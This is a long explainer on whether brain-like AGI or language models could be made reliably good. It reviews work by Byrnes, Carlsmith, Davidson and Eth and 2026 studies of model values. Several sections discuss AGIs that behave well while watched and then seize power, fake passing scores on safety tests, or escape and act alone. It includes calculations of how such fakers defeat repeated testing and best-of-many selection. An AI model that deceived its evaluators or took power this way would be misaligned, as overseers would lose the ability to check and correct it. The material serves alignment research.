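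*On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) collects many studies in which powerful people showed less compassion, read others' emotions less accurately and were less bothered by receiving more than their share. But the review focuses on harm, so it is a poor guide to how often power does none. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, concludes that "power corrupts" is too simple, because power can make people behave better or worse. One theory is that powerful people care more about rules because the rules protect their position.

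Power might change people's character or only tempt them more. To find out which, researchers could give people power, take it away and see whether they went back to behaving as before. If they did, the power had mostly given them an opportunity to misbehave. A lasting change would be worse for an AGI's developers, because they could not undo it by reducing the AGI's powers.

Even an AGI that never changed would be hard to judge in advance if power reveals character. Elections and promotions let people watch someone handle a little power before giving them more. This works fairly well on people who want immediate rewards, but an AGI that understood the process could behave well until it received its last promotion.

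### Would decency survive without a chance of being caught?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about how far decency depends on other people. They disagree about whether the pride and shame that grow out of Approval Reward would still restrain a mind far more powerful than anyone around it.

A simple inequality shows what is at stake. Someone will stay honest if

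*G* < *qS* + *P*,

where *G* is what they would gain from a lie, *q* is the chance that others find out, *S* is the shame they would feel if that happened, and *P* is how bad they would feel about being a liar even if nobody ever knew. Suppose that the lie is worth 10 and the shame would be 1,000. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, the expected shame is 20 and the person tells the truth. If they become clever enough to reduce that chance to 0.1 per cent, the expected shame is only 1 and they lie, unless *P* is at least 9.

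The pessimist thinks that *P* fades without real experiences of approval and of being caught. People's behavior tends to deteriorate when they lose all social contact or have unchecked power over others.

The optimist replies that if people need such reminders, researchers could find out why. Perhaps the need depends on a brain setting that an AGI's programmers could change. The pessimist doubts this because he suspects the need has deeper causes.

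The optimist also reexamines Byrnes's own habit of honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would not much mind. But he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident that he is right, though this may really annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should bother him more. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing by that standard, even in private.

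This is a reasonable argument, but it rests on one unusually scrupulous person's account of himself. People are sometimes wrong about why they behave well, and Byrnes has always lived among others who could catch him misbehaving.

Both sides agree that fear of being caught is a bad substitute for kindness. A ruthless AGI that was afraid of being caught would wait until it had a very good plan. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

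Byrnes thinks the source of the pride matters. One way to become proud of something is to admire people who value it. An AGI that learned honesty this way might learn to seem honest, since that is what earns approval. Another way is to enjoy the thing itself and later build a self-image around it. He suspects that his own honesty began with a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. He hopes that an AGI could develop a similar pride in finding and sharing the truth, and that this pride would depend less on other people's reactions. Some details of how this works are still hazy to him.

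Copying could make the pessimist's problem worse. People get their reminders from others who see things differently, but an AGI that spent most of its time with copies of itself might get approval from minds that found the same excuses convincing.

However, having a single mind in charge could sometimes be an advantage. The pessimist worries that an AGI that loved human happiness and also respected social norms might slowly shift the norms until they allowed it to put everyone in a permanent state of bliss. Human customs have drifted a long way without anybody planning it. The optimist answers that customs drift because nobody is in charge of them, whereas one far-sighted AGI could notice the drift and object. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable. He thinks it depends on how strong Sympathy Reward is compared with the AGI's other motives, and nobody knows the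 right strength.

### Should anyone trust one person with everything?

If no human could safely hold unlimited power, a perfect copy of human values would not be enough to make an AGI safe. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether a worry about machines also applies to people.

The worry is that human value is fragile. A superintelligence with almost the right goal may want what we want in all the situations people normally meet, but it would use its enormous power to search far beyond them, where its goal and ours may have nothing in common. If its goal leaves out boredom, for example, it might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated forever. AI safety researchers call a mind whose ideal future would be worthless to us a "paperclipper", after an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips.

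People's goals also differ slightly. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on most everyday questions, but with control of the whole universe, a classical utilitarian might fill it with bliss and a negative utilitarian might leave it empty. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then head in opposite directions. The agreement between countries in Schwartz's surveys is mostly about everyday questions, where moral systems overlap.

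Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you should trust nobody but yourself, and not even yourself next year, since a book or a love affair might change your values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would use such power far better than a paperclipper would. But anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion must reject one of the argument's steps or explain what would make people's values converge. Carlsmith calls convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly.

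The claim that small errors destroy all value looks like a weak step in the argument. Carlsmith quotes a reply that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet programs that learn to generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. This is more reassuring about systems that learn values from examples than about brain-like AGI, because programmers would write a brain-like AGI's reward function themselves and might leave out a whole drive.

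Carlsmith also suggests that the problem is more about the balance of power than about values. People have never had identical goals, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and limited strength stop any one person from imposing their goals on the rest. As a result, we have mostly not had to find out what other people would do with unchecked power. On this view, giving one mind that much power would be a mistake, whatever its values.

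Having several powerful minds would not by itself keep people safe. Carlsmith imagines a world divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks. The two groups might bargain with each other and ignore people completely. Minds with good values would need enough power to protect themselves, though not enough to rule.

One reader objected that Carlsmith's reasoning would also count against ordinary population growth. Each new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, but hardly anyone would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader saw no reason why billions of AIs of roughly human ability should be worse, provided that they were not warlike and did not unite against humans. The comparison works best for many different minds, because billions of copies of one mind would be much more likely to unite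 against humans.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) compares an AI that seizes control of the world with a person who uses AI to do so. He starts from the claim that the AI systems of the time were more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Developers reward an AI for behaving well and can watch it closely during training, while evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty.

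The comparison should be between the AIs that would try to take over and the people who would, because most of either might never try. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better, and the scores are normally distributed. Suppose also that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and anyone who scores below −2 would seize power. The people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, so the AIs could be better on average and still make worse dictators. They would also seize power more often, 16 per cent of the time compared with 2 per cent for people.

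Davidson sketches a similar graph and then questions it. Whether a mind seizes power may depend less on its ultimate goals than on whether it respects laws and other people's freedom. An AI could want good things for everyone and still be willing to take over to achieve them. In that case, a takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but would be weaker evidence about its other values.

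The selection effect could also be severe for people. If 1 per cent of people are callous, and they are 50 times as likely as others to seize the world when they get the chance, about a third of those who seized it would be callous. Davidson adds that a human dictator might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI, but a dictator who already had everything would have fewer reasons to hurt people. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

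He also gives a reason to doubt this. Developers may train future AIs mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done rather than being kind, and such systems might use the future for something people would find almost worthless. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter said that he and others had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. He added that readers were treating Davidson's "might be worse" as "will be worse".

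Neither side of this debate fully describes brain-like AGI. Davidson's hopes for AI depend on a kind of training that Byrnes does not expect to work on brain-like systems. A social-instinct AGI that kept Schadenfreude Reward could be as vengeful as a human dictator, and one without it could still be callous or convinced that it knew best.

Developers would also face a different selection effect from the one Davidson describes. An AGI that they put in control of something important would not have to be the sort of mind that grabs power, so they could hope for something closer to a mind picked at random. If it took control against their wishes, they would learn something bad about its character, but too late.

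### When the worry weakens

A single draw is most dangerous in the future that Byrnes expects. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the first brain-like AGI could become superintelligent before anyone, even the company that built it, had put it to work. It could then gain a lead that nobody could overcome. If he is right, the first draw might be the only one that matters, even though he assumes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that many other groups would be at most a year or two behind, and quite possibly only a few months.

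Slower progress would give systems built later time to affect the outcome. If five developers had systems of similar strength, a dangerous one would have to contend with four others, and the chance that most were dangerous could be far lower than the chance that any given one was. But that depends on how independent the systems' values are. Five companies that hired from the same laboratories, copied the same published reward function and trained on the same data might build systems with nearly the same values.

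Using different designs would help more than using similar systems from different companies. A developer could also build variety into its own systems, for example by having one design do the work and another audit it. But the developer would then have to understand two kinds of mind instead of one, and each extra design adds another chance that one of them is dangerous. Variety is therefore a better defence against many moderately powerful systems than against a single system that could do irreversible harm.

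Gradual deployment would help if faults appeared early. A company that started with ten copies in low-stakes jobs could fix or withdraw them before it ran a million. It would probably notice a careless or easily corrupted AGI at this stage, but it might miss a patient and deceptive one.

Limits on power would help even if every copy shared the same fault. If each copy could spend only small sums, could not change its own code and needed a person's approval for anything irreversible, the fault might cause thousands of small losses instead of one that nobody could repair. The limits would have to apply to the copies as a group as well as individually, because a thousand copies that could each move €1,000 could together move €1 million.

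## Could developers raise, test, choose or edit their way to a good one?

Developers could raise a humanlike AGI carefully, test it before giving it any responsibility, train many and keep the best, or change the drives they put into it, so they would not have to accept the first one the design produced. Parents, examiners, employers and dog breeders have long used versions of these four methods.

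### Raising an AGI in a loving family

People who first hear about the problem often suggest raising an AGI like a child, with kind but occasionally strict parents. Byrnes answers that the result depends on what is being raised. He points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way from birth, and that the stories often end with someone losing a limb.

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky compares kind parenting to a lever, which does nothing without the machinery it controls. The title comes from a television story about a captured alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain who captured it takes a lever from its bridge back to his own ship, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky thinks people notice parenting because it differs between families, and overlook the machinery in a child's brain because practically every child has it.

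His main argument comes from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and grow fur in response. Similarly, a mind that becomes kind when people treat it kindly needs a more complex design than a mind that is kind whatever happens. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would still want that however kindly people raised it. Programmers who don't know how to write kindness therefore can't avoid the problem by writing a mind that will learn it from its upbringing.

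One reader pointed out an exception to the rule about extra complexity. A general ability can include many specific ones without adding complexity. For example, a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. An AGI that was good at learning would certainly learn what its parents wanted. But Byrnes's callous acquaintances also know what decent people want, and they aren't motivated by it.

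Yudkowsky accepts that an AI's upbringing would affect what it grows into, but only in the ways its programmers had made the young AI respond to that upbringing. So his objection is strongest against raising a system whose drives nobody has thought about. In 2017, Jilk and his colleagues discussed raising a brain-like AGI in a family, and they wanted developers to install human social drives first. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, though he doubts that a family is necessary or practical.

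### Would a good childhood last?

*Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* compares two accounts of growing up. In one, children learn habits of thought and behaviour and keep them for life. In the other, which Byrnes thinks is mostly right, people keep learning and settle into whatever habits suit their innate rewards in their current surroundings. For example, a girl might be obedient at home and reckless with her friends, but no longer be either when she is forty.

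His evidence includes the weak effect of ordinary homes on adult personality and how quickly whole societies change their minds. Most Americans opposed gay marriage in the 1990s and most now support it, a change too fast to come only from new generations replacing old ones. People also try many ways of living over a long life, including some that their parents had hidden from them or made unattractive.

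Parents have limited control over a child's values, even while the child is at home. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts gets that pleasure with every such thought, which Byrnes imagines might be 3,000 times a day. The parents offer praise a few times a day, for behaviour they happen to see, and the child may not like it. Developers would have more control, because they would write an AGI's rewards and might learn to read some of its thoughts.

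But once the AGI was at work, it would keep learning from customers, rivals and its own successes. Byrnes therefore suggests starting by assuming that an AGI's childhood will not matter in the long run, then looking for exceptions.

Early experience can shape people into adulthood. Childhood phobias sometimes last, and regional accents usually do. People from very different cultures and religions grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe deprivation can do lasting damage. A reader of Byrnes's essay added that there may be too many ways of living to explore in one lifetime, so where a person starts can affect where they end up. An AGI's childhood could also be much stranger than any human one, and the AGI might do something irreversible before adult experience corrected its early wants, or rewrite its own code to make those wants permanent.

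Time is a practical obstacle. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might run 1,000 times as fast as a person, although he is unsure of the figure. At that speed, it could live through 20 years in about a week. If its upbringing required 5,000 hours of conversation with a human family, the conversations alone would take nearly seven months, and a company that skipped them could finish far sooner. Ten copies could talk to ten people at once and combine what they learned, which would save time but might teach them a little less.

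Byrnes would rather have the AGI learn mostly by watching people, since it could watch videos at high speed. He points to anthropological evidence that children in most societies learn this way, with little direct teaching. Developers, unlike parents of teenagers, could also choose whom the AGI admired. But he thinks videos could develop only Sympathy Reward, the pleasure in other people's pleasure. Approval Reward needs people who react to the AGI itself, so the AGI would still have to talk with people.

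In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AGI might learn only to seem honest from the people it admires, since that is enough to earn their approval. He thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people's next reactions depend on how the AGI comes across. The AGI could therefore become good at flattery even if its role model were excellent.

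### What passing a test would show

Suppose developers have a test that catches 90 per cent of bad minds and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones. If an AGI passes, the probability that it is good also depends on the base rate, the share of minds that were bad before testing.

Take 1,000 minds, of which 1 per cent are bad. The test misses one of the 10 bad minds and passes 891 of the 990 good ones, so only one in 892 of the minds that pass is bad. If 90 per cent are bad, it misses 90 of the 900 bad minds and passes 90 of the 100 good ones, and half of those that pass are bad. The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is easiest to write in odds:

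odds of bad after passing = odds of bad before × (share of bad minds that pass ÷ share of good minds that pass)

For this test the last fraction is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so a pass divides the odds by nine.

| Share of minds that are bad | Share of all minds that pass | Chance that a mind that passes is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 99% | 11% | 92% |

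Nobody knows which row would describe brain-like AGI. If Byrnes is right about systems without social instincts, they belong at or below the bottom row. A system with a faithful copy of human drives might belong near the top, depending on how well people would behave with an AGI's powers. Two developers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same passed test because they disagree about the base rate.

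Developers could try to measure what fraction of AGIs are bad. If a test flags 90 per cent of bad AGIs and 10 per cent of good ones, it will flag a fraction 0.1 + 0.8*b* of all AGIs, where *b* is the fraction that are bad. A developer who trained 100 AGIs from scratch and saw 82 fail could infer that about 90 per cent were bad. However, this works only if the test's accuracy is known, and to find that out, developers would need AGIs that they already knew to be good or bad. If every bad AGI could cheat, the test would flag only about 10 per cent of the good ones, and all the bad ones would pass.

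Some employers already give applicants integrity tests, which ask about honesty, past misconduct and attitudes to theft. In 2012, Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled studies of these tests and estimated a correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with misconduct at work. In 1993, Deniz Ones and colleagues had estimated 0.41 for job performance, so experts disagree about how useful the tests are. The link with misconduct was stronger when workers reported their own misdeeds than when employers or colleagues did. Perhaps some people who admit little on the test also admit little about their later conduct at work.

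Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10 per cent of the differences in misconduct. A test with that correlation can still save a chain of shops money when it hires thousands of people, but it is much less useful for deciding whether one particular person can safely be given control of everything.

People can also fake good results on personality questionnaires. Volunteers asked to make a good impression typically raise their scores by about half a standard deviation or more. Suppose that scores follow two bell curves, one for good minds and one for bad, with the pass mark halfway between their averages. For the test to be right about 90 per cent of each group, the averages must be about 2.6 standard deviations apart. If the bad minds then raise their scores by one standard deviation, the test catches 61 per cent of them instead of 90. If 90 per cent of the minds tested are bad,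 this faking raises the share of bad minds among those that pass from 50 to about 80 per cent.

Repeated testing keeps helping only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose that 90 per cent of minds are bad, and that one bad mind in 20 can fake any test while the others pass only by luck. Suppose also that the first test rejects 90 per cent of the bad minds, and that each test wrongly rejects a tenth of the good minds that take it. After the first test, 50 per cent of the minds that pass are bad. A second test lowers that share to 37 per cent. The share then rises, because each further test removes good minds but no fakers. By the tenth test it is 56 per cent, higher than after the first.

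Psychologists have also designed their tests for human minds. For example, asking people whether they enjoy others' failures helps identify spiteful people. An AGI without Schadenfreude Reward could truthfully answer no and still not care whether people lived or died. Its developers would need tests for ways of being dangerous that no human has, and nobody could check those tests against a human population.

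### Choosing the best of many

Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like AGI would be cheap, so a company might train 100 and keep the one that seemed kindest. If kindness follows a bell curve, the kindest of 100 candidates is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But developers would have to choose by test scores, and some candidates would score highly partly because they were lucky on the day or good at tests.

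If the test correlates at *r* with the real trait, the candidate with the best score will on average have real kindness of

*r* × *m*,

where *m* is the average top score among that many candidates, measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5 and 100 candidates, this is 0.5 × 2.5, or about 1.25. The winner would on average be kinder than about 89 per cent of the group it came from. The table gives the expected kindness of the top scorer, in standard deviations above the mean.

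| Candidates | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

If a company has 100 candidates and a test that correlates at 0.5, raising the correlation to 0.8 helps slightly more than increasing the number of candidates to 10,000.

Choosing the best scorer helps most in avoiding the worst outcomes. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with kindness, the best scorer of 100 candidates still has about an 8 per cent chance of being less kind than average. But its chance of being more than two standard deviations below average is only about one in 8,000, compared with one in 44 for a candidate picked at random.

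Those odds assume that high scores come from kindness and luck. But if each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous and able to fake a perfect score, a pool of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one faker, which will get the highest score or tie for it. A candidate picked at random would be a faker only 1 per cent of the time. When developers suspect expert fakers, they would do better to reject poor scorers and pick at random from the rest than to pick the highest scorer.

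Candidates also come from a design, and choosing among them cannot take developers far beyond what that design tends to produce. If the average candidate were five standard deviations below the human mean, and candidates varied as much as humans do, the best scorer of 100 on the same test would still be nearly four below. A test for kindness would also leave the winner's other traits close to a random draw, except for those correlated with kindness. The winner might be kind but extremely gullible, which would be a problem if it ran a bank.

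### Copying an especially good person

Developers could also pick a person instead of an untried mind. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) suggests scanning the brains of particularly intelligent and ethical people and running whole brain emulations of them. These emulations would work on the harder problem of building more powerful AI safely. Eth thinks emulations of people from many cultures could begin to represent what humanity as a whole would want.

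Developers would know far more about such a donor than they could learn from a test. Relatives, colleagues and people who lost arguments to the donor could describe forty years of conduct, and kindness ratings based on their accounts might correlate with real kindness at 0.8. Choosing the highest-rated of 100 people should then give a donor about two standard deviations kinder than average.

Eth suggests that people might choose well, since most would want to upload someone more ethical than themselves, especially with so much at stake, and there would probably be a public debate about whom to choose. But voters often admire leaders who are generous to their own side, and the two sides of a civil war might name very different people as the most ethical person alive. Eth concedes that market forces could overwhelm these preferences. If employers copied the most profitable workers, and profitability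 were unrelated to kindness, the average emulation would be no kinder than the average person.

The strongest objection is that an emulation would live in very different conditions from its donor. Running 1,000 times as fast as a person, it would live through a century in about five weeks. It could have thousands of copies, no body, and possibly power over people who could no longer check it. The donor behaved well while living among neighbours, subject to illness and other people's disapproval. Bendahan and colleagues found that honest students were not immune to the effects of a small amount of power over money, so a lifetime of good conduct would be only weak evidence of how the emulation would behave. Byrnes briefly makes the same point, that emulations would keep some of the problems of brain-like AGI, particularly those caused by imbalances of power and new technology. He also expects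 it to be hard to get emulations running without dangerous long-term changes in personality.

Eth expects the first emulations to be manageable, because there are already billions of minds of human ability and none has taken over the world. The brain's untidy structure would also make an emulation hard to improve quickly, so people would have time to stop a bad one. Small errors in the copy might not matter much, because brains tolerate small disturbances. Each deliberate modification would risk changing an emulation's values, but emulations would presumably refuse changes that would make them people they did not want to be. This would protect them less against a long series of small changes, each of which looks harmless to an emulation that has accepted the earlier ones.

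If brain-like AGI comes before good brain scans, developers will have no scanned donor to copy. Nobody can yet scan a human brain in the detail required, and Eth thinks doing so would probably take probes far smaller than a cell. He also warns that work on emulation could help people build AGI loosely based on the brain, which he considers the least safe kind. Byrnes has considered asking an AGI to invent the scanning technology quickly, perhaps with injectable microscopic robots, but calls this a long shot even for a superintelligence.

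### Editing the drives

Breeders have changed the social behaviour of animals without understanding how. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes for tameness, letting only the friendliest have young. After several generations some of the foxes sought out people, wagged their tails and whimpered for attention. Programmers could edit an AGI's drives much more directly, if they understood them.

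Byrnes thinks the circuits behind compassion and spite are separate enough that programmers could turn spite down and compassion up. If they made an AGI treat everyone as a friend, neither Schadenfreude Reward nor Provocation Reward would ever occur.

Byrnes argues that an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough. He worries more that it might misunderstand people who feel spite and respond to them wrongly, because on his theory sympathy works partly by briefly reproducing in oneself what another person feels. Developers might have to leave in a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or find a method that doesn't imitate the brain. He also warns that some other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

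Strengthening Sympathy Reward may be worse, even though it looks safer. Byrnes expects that an AGI with nothing to balance its sympathy would force pleasure on people. In humans, Approval Reward counters this tendency by leading them to take pride in respecting others' wishes and following social norms.

The balance between an AGI's sympathy and its shame is hard to set. Suppose that sympathy gives an AGI 10 units of satisfaction for each person it forces into permanent bliss, and that it feels 50 units of shame at being a mind that forces people. If the shame is the same however many people it forces, the AGI will leave one person alone but will force six, because six bring 60 units of satisfaction. If it instead feels 50 units of shame for each victim, it will leave everyone alone. But if a programmer who wants a kinder machine then makes its sympathy six times as strong, each victim will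 bring 60 units of satisfaction, and the AGI will force everyone.

Byrnes argues that a workable balance exists. A strong enough Sympathy Reward would override everything else and a weak enough one would do nothing, so at some strengths in between it should matter without taking over. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, and it doesn't establish how wide the range is. Most people seem to be within that range, since they would not force their friends into a machine that gave them endless pleasure. But most people also could not force the whole world into one, so they have never faced that temptation.

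Programmers would also have to decide whom the AGI cared about. Byrnes leans towards having it care directly about people and not animals, and expects animals to do well because most people want them to, at least when that requires no sacrifice. Factory farming shows that this condition matters a lot, because people let animals suffer when preventing it would mean giving something up.

Programmers can't make any of these edits until they can get a drive to respond to the right thing. The AGI would learn its own concept of a happy person, and programmers would have to find that concept and connect it to the reward. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI watch many people and then looking inside it for the concept. Programmers would then have to decide whether to keep correcting the connection, and both options carry risks. Suppose they teach the AGI to recognise happiness from smiling faces.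 If they keep teaching it this way, a new technology might one day produce smiles without happiness, and the AGI would learn to want those. If they stop, its understanding will keep changing, and what they taught it may come to mean something nobody intended. Byrnes thinks they should accept the first risk if they must choose, partly because people already live with it.

Another possible edit is to make AGIs more cautious. A reader of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposed making them so averse to risk that they would accept a small, certain payment over a gamble on taking power. Byrnes replied that this could also make them dishonest. If people are certain to pay for advice that sounds good but might reject advice that is true, a cautious AGI will tell them what they like to hear. The reader answered that such an AGI would work hard for a small but almost certain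 reduction in danger. Its honesty would still depend on people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

### A disagreeable nerd on purpose

Byrnes's current favourite target is what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", rather than a copy of the average person. This mind would badly want to understand things, enjoy telling others what it had found, and refuse to drop an argument just to be pleasant. It could read every book and website but not change anything. Its job would be to work out how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and explain the options to people, who would decide.

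He prefers this to three other motives. An AGI that wanted to be helpful would probably become a flatterer, because people rarely find it kind to be told repeatedly that they are wrong. An AGI devoted to one technical problem, such as curing cancer, would leave other developers free to build a dangerous system a few months later. An AGI that set out to protect the world by itself could succeed, but everyone's future would then depend on whether its idea of good was exactly right. The nerd would still let people choose what to do, unless it became persuasive enough to choose for them.

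Byrnes wants an AGI that cares about people and doesn't mind annoying them. Some people resemble this closely enough for developers to learn from them, but the combination is uncommon. Personality researchers treat compassion and politeness as parts of one trait, agreeableness, because people who have more of one tend to have more of the other. Byrnes counts himself as roughly the type he wants. He suspects that he likes the idea partly because it is familiar, though he also notes that many people who do good work on AI safety have this temperament.

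He would produce it the way he thinks he became honest himself, by starting with a love of understanding and developing pride in sharing the truth. A love of understanding would not help by itself, because any capable planner will want to avoid confusion, which gets in the way of its goals. He thinks the pride can develop when someone who enjoys ideas comes to admire people who share ideas, and wants to be someone they would admire.

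A second possible mechanism involves a mistaken belief about other people. A child who loves trains may enjoy telling people about them because he expects everyone else to love hearing about them. If an AGI's pleasure in sharing what it learned depended on a false belief like this, it would lose the pleasure as it got smarter. Byrnes now suspects that the pleasure comes from a leak between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about other people, which better knowledge would not remove. He calls the question very important and has not settled it.

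Byrnes says he hates the plan, expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the others seem worse. Human nerds with his temperament don't agree on everything, so wanting the truth doesn't guarantee finding it, though an AGI might be much better at both. People might ignore its advice, especially if it were unpleasant. An AGI that cared too much about the future might escape and act alone, while one that cared too little might not bother with the hardest parts of the problem. He thinks some people are in between, which suggests the balance is possible.

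He is also uneasy about how complicated the recipe is. Nobody who knew about computers but not about people would try to make a machine honest by combining a dislike of confusion with a wish to be admired. Either the recipe is too fragile to trust in a superintelligence, or it is an example of a simpler principle that researchers have not yet found.

If the AGI were scrupulously honest, the other remedies would be easier, because developers could ask it what it wanted and believe the answer. But they would first have to establish that it was honest, and a skilled liar would pass the same tests.

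Byrnes plans to study human personality next to work out which combinations of innate drives produce sincere truth-seekers and which produce people who say whatever pleases their listeners. He argues that genes strongly affect which kind of adult someone becomes, but no one yet has a detailed theory of how.

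## Is a language model a narrower draw from human values?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about values far more uniformly than people do. On thousands of everyday dilemmas, ten leading models from American and Chinese companies had almost identical priorities, while people differed widely. But these answers come from the character each model plays by default, and the same model can play many others.

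### One system, many characters

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The text has a vast number of authors, so a good prediction depends on who is writing. After "Dear customer, your account has been suspended", a bank clerk and a fraudster would continue differently, and a model that predicts well can continue as either.

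The second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers give it sample answers to copy, and reward it for answers that people rate highly and for succeeding at tasks a computer can check, such as maths problems.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their view, someone who chats with Claude is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

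A simplified calculation shows how a little training could select a whole character. Suppose that after pretraining, a model is equally likely to continue as a careful assistant or a careless one, and that the careful one is twice as likely to give each sample answer used in training. After ten such answers, the odds favour the careful character by about 1,000 to one (2¹⁰). The model would also pick up whatever else careful characters tend to do in its pretraining text, even if no sample answer showed it. This could also explain why narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes makes a model broadly malicious.

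Users can get a different character from a language model with a one-sentence prompt, but a brain-like AGI would have only the one set of values its rewards gave it. Its developers would find out what those values were only as they formed.

Several groups have tested how easily the character changes. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) prompted models with values from Schwartz's theory, and the models' questionnaire answers were consistent with data from people. The researchers make no claim about what goes on inside the models. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained 11 personas into three models whose weights anyone can download. These personas held up better than ones created with a prompt or by adjusting a model's internal activity as it ran.

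A model can also lose its default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) traces that character to one direction in a model's internal activity, which tracks how much the model acts like an assistant. The paper calls the model's position along this direction "somewhat fragile", because users can deliberately push the model away from the assistant end and some ordinary conversations make it drift. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes in its article on persona vectors that the chatbot Grok briefly called itself "MechaHitler", and says that shaping its own models' characters is "more of an art than a science".

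### How much less do models differ than people?

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, about topics such as careers, money and family. Two language models wrote possible responses, each meant to express one of Schwartz's ten types of value, and the team arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. Ten models answered the questions, though one answered only a tenth of them. Forty-seven Americans also answered questions, on about 110 scenarios each.

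The team counted how often each participant chose each type of value, which gave everyone a profile of ten numbers. Any two models' profiles correlated at between 0.99 and 1.00. The correlation between two people's profiles ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so some pairs had nearly opposite priorities.

Chance exaggerates the contrast between people and models. With about 107 answers per person, it typically shifts each of the ten numbers in a person's profile by about 3 percentage points. If the true numbers differ from one another by about as much, the measured profiles of two people with identical values would correlate at only about 0.5. The models answered thousands of questions in five wordings, so chance hardly affected their profiles. Still, chance would rarely push the correlation between two like-minded people as low as −0.79.

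The models' average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average of the 47 people. We might expect this of systems that learned from many writers and were then rewarded for answers that most raters liked. Such a system could match the average of a population without resembling any particular member.

A correlation compares the order of priorities but not their strength. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries and placed the answers on the same ten scales as those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The table shows some of the models. For comparison, the average distance between people was 0.527.

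| Model | Distance from the average human | Variation in the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | 0.181 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.066 | 0.065 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 0.128 |

Of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, 11 varied less than the people of any country. But most were centred unusually far from the average human. Commercial models with private internals averaged 0.984, and freely downloadable ones 0.752. Most leading models came closest to a type of person who scores high on excitement, power and independence and makes up only about a tenth of the survey's respondents.

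The comparison of spreads favors the models because it compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of thousands of different people. A single person who answered 150,000 questions would probably also be more consistent than a nation. It would be fairer to compare people with separately trained models.

The findings of these two studies also differ on which values the models favour. Huang and colleagues found that models gave most weight to self-direction, universalism and benevolence on a standard questionnaire, and little to excitement. Zhang and colleagues found that excitement ranked first for nine of their 12 commercial models. Both teams tested GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The evidence that models resemble one another is therefore stronger than the evidence about what their values are.

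Models also resemble one another on social emotions. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' and people's ratings on a six-point scale. The models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.72 on average but with people's at 0.47. People also consistently spread their answers over more of the scale.

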